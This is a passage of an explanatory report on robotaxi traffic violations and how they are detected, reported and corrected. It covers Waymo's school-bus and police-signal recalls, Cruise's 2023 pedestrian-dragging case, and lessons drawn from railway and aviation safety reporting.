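The school-bus recall shows how a software update can introduce a new violation. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, a car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Testing the prediction software alone might not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when the software ran with the older feature.

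Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, from 22 September. NHTSA opened a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October, citing media reports as the reason. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that, according to the district's lawyer, five of them happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district later described a 20th citation, issued after Waymo said it had finished the updates, though a citation can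 come some time after the offence.

Atlanta's schools knew of six more passes, bringing the total for the two cities to 26, while Waymo's filing lists 12 citations. The figures differ because the districts counted every illegal pass, while Waymo counted only citations that it traced to this fault.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's request was reasonable because a limit on hours would have protected the children whether or not Waymo's fix worked. Waymo believed its fix had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

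A document held by the Oregon Legislature quotes a man who lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said. A test in a car park can show whether the software recognises a stop arm, but it lacks the surrounding traffic that affects the software's predictions.

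In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the remedy had failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The inquiry has not reached a finding. If the remedy did fail, it may have fixed only one of several causes, or a later update may have brought the behaviour back.

### Police hand signals

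On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction as a police officer had directed. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car had interpreted the signal correctly, but its software did not keep applying the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo linked no other crash to this fault.

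Waymo began installing a repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. Federal rules require a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days, but the period starts when it decides that a defect exists. AutoSpies attributes some of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

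This recall came after the repair, whereas the freeway recalls warned the public before a permanent repair was ready. Until the recall, officers directing traffic had no public warning that a Waymo might move off after losing sight of a stop signal. With a warning, police could, for example, have kept an officer in front of any Waymo they had stopped.

### How a safe fleet can keep breaking its limits

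Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and points to its crash record. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Raw crash counts do not refute these claims. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) found that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, but it does not report mileage or fault, and Waymo has by far the largest fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles fell.

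The violations are too rare to affect such a rate much. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days that include the 11 autumn incidents. That is one incident for every 260,000 trips, though most trips never use a freeway. If each incident had a 1% chance of causing a serious crash, the expected number of crashes would be 0.11, so there would most likely be none even if the cars were doing something dangerous.

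An average can also hide a high risk in one place. Suppose a fleet crashes 80% less often than human drivers on ordinary roads, but five times as often as they do in work zones, where it drives 1% of its miles. Its overall crash rate, with the human rate set at 1, is

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.248.

The company could truthfully advertise 75% fewer crashes, even though a road worker would be much safer among human drivers. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the human crash rate is the same everywhere.

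The overall rate is useful to passengers choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, but a road crew needs to know how often cars enter lanes closed by cones, because the crew works there assuming no traffic will come. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and Waymo's critics have not shown that humans do so less often per mile. Still, 24 episodes in seven months make it harder to accept the company's description of them as "largely isolated incidents."

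### What Cruise left out

After a crash in October 2023, Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but regulators did not. Exponent, a consulting firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car responded as programmed by moving to leave the traffic lane, and it reached nearly 8 mph with the woman underneath.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and, according to the company, played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the video instead of describing what happened, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to mislead them. Cruise paid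 for the investigation, though the report was critical of the company.

The month after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the company recalled 950 vehicles to correct how their software responded after a crash. It received three penalties in 2024.

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | crash reports that left out the dragging |
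| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | a false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The penalties of about $2.1 million were small compared with the roughly $2.7 billion that General Motors lost on Cruise in 2023. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operation nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work. This supports the argument for permits that an authority can withdraw, although General Motors also cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition.

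### Who notices a violation

Every way of detecting violations misses some of them.

| Channel | Case it found | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | the first known school-bus violation, in September 2025 | events that the software misread |
| Police officers | the illegal U-turn in San Bruno | anything that happens when no officer is nearby |
| Public video | the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 | violations on empty roads |
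| Mandatory crash reports | a child struck near a school in Santa Monica | violations without a crash |

Waymo's June filing lists failure to recognise the construction zone as one of the two causes of the entries. A car that does not recognise the zone will not flag the entry in its log. The company can find such cases by comparing the cars' recorded paths with road authorities' lists of closures, provided the lists give the exact lanes and times.

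The police don't always report what they see. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* says the Highway Patrol used several cars to hold back the Waymo on Interstate 280 but had not communicated with the company about the incident. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* found no report of a citation either, although California's notices of noncompliance had been available since July. Arizona and Texas let officers cite the registered owner of a driverless car, as the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) explains, but a citation still depends on an officer deciding to issue one.

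NHTSA opened its investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) on 28 January, after receiving a crash report under its standing order on automated vehicles. The order requires companies to report certain crashes. It would not have required them to report vehicles entering closed lanes without hitting anything, so a regulator relying on the order alone could have missed every such entry.

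Two imperfect channels can help to estimate how much both of them miss. Suppose a company's logs reveal 12 entries into closed lanes, road crews report 8, and 6 entries are on both lists. The logs caught 6 of the crews' 8, or 75%. If they also caught 75% of all entries, the total is 12/0.75 = 16. The two lists together contain 14 different entries, so about two escaped both. In general, with n₁ and n₂ events on the lists and m on both, the estimated total is

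N = n₁n₂/m.

The estimate assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. Dramatic events tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. It's still more informative than a single count from the company.

### What railways and airlines do differently

When a train passes a red signal without permission, British railways call it a signal passed at danger. Track equipment registers the train beyond the signal, so detection does not depend on the driver or the train's own computer. The driver must stop and contact the signaller. The railway then investigates and scores the event by how close it came to an accident and how serious that accident could have been. A train that stopped a metre past an isolated signal gets a different score from one that reached a busy junction, even if neither hit anything.

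A similar score would help with closed lanes. A car that clips the start of a taper at 15 mph and leaves is less alarming than one that passes a road crew at 60 mph, but each is a single entry in Waymo's recall counts.

Good detection of violations has not always led to their correction. On 5 October 1999 a train passed signal SN109 while it was red near Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The railway had recorded these incidents but had not corrected the signal's poor visibility. Britain later fitted equipment that automatically brakes trains at many red signals, so safety at those signals depended less on people acting on reports.

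Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that instruments do not record. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names and warns the industry about hazards. NASA runs the system because aviation workers would be less open with the FAA, which can punish them. The FAA waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports within 10 days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

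A similar system for robotaxis could collect reports from remote assistants, test drivers and road workers. An assistant who had seen three cars approach the same confusing layout of cones could report it before any car drove through, and other companies could check their software against that layout. Because the reports would be voluntary, a regulator could not use them to tell whether violations were becoming more common. That would require compulsory reporting and a count of the closures the cars passed.

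### From the first violation to the return to service

These cases suggest an order of steps for an operator that discovers a violation.

1. **Contain it.** The operator stops the car or guides it away from people, then keeps the rest of the fleet out of similar places, because every car runs the same software. The first restriction should be wider than the suspected cause. Waymo's change of 6 November was too narrow to prevent the entries three days later.
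2. **Preserve the data.** It saves the sensor recordings, software version, map and messages to remote assistants before an update or routine deletion removes them. Without the old software, engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault.
3. **Report it.** The authority needs the known facts immediately, beginning with the worst, even if nobody has found the cause. A report can be corrected later. Cruise's silence about the dragging became a second offence.
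4. **Narrow the operating scope.** Emergency containment may stop more services than necessary. Once the operator knows roughly where the danger lies, it can restore safe services and keep the risky ones closed, as Waymo did by staying on surface streets.
5. **Repair the cause.** Engineers check how the faulty function interacts with others, since the school-bus fault came from a combination of two.
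6. **Test the repair.** They replay the original incidents and then try conditions that the developers of the repair have not seen.
7. **Restore the service in stages.** A few cars return first, and the operator decides beforehand what would make it withdraw them.

Reporting a fault comes before repairing it because other people can then protect themselves until it is fixed. For example, a highway authority that knew about the closed-lane fault could park a heavy truck behind the cones to shield its workers.

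The operator can test the cars much faster by counting closures than by waiting six months for a clean record. If the cars passed 3,000 closures without entering one, the 3/m rule used earlier for heavy rain would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Fifty cars with safety drivers, each passing four closures a night, would reach that number in 15 nights. The closures have to differ, because passing the same row of cones 3,000 times would provide little evidence about other closures. Safety drivers should also record every intervention, because a trip that needed one is a failure of the software.

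The rule for withdrawing the cars again should be equally specific. It could require Waymo to take its whole fleet off freeways after one car enters a closed lane, until engineers understand why. Under that rule, Waymo would have stopped freeway driving after the first entry in October and might have avoided up to ten others. Passengers would lose freeway rides more often, which would give the company a strong reason to test for longer before restoring the service.
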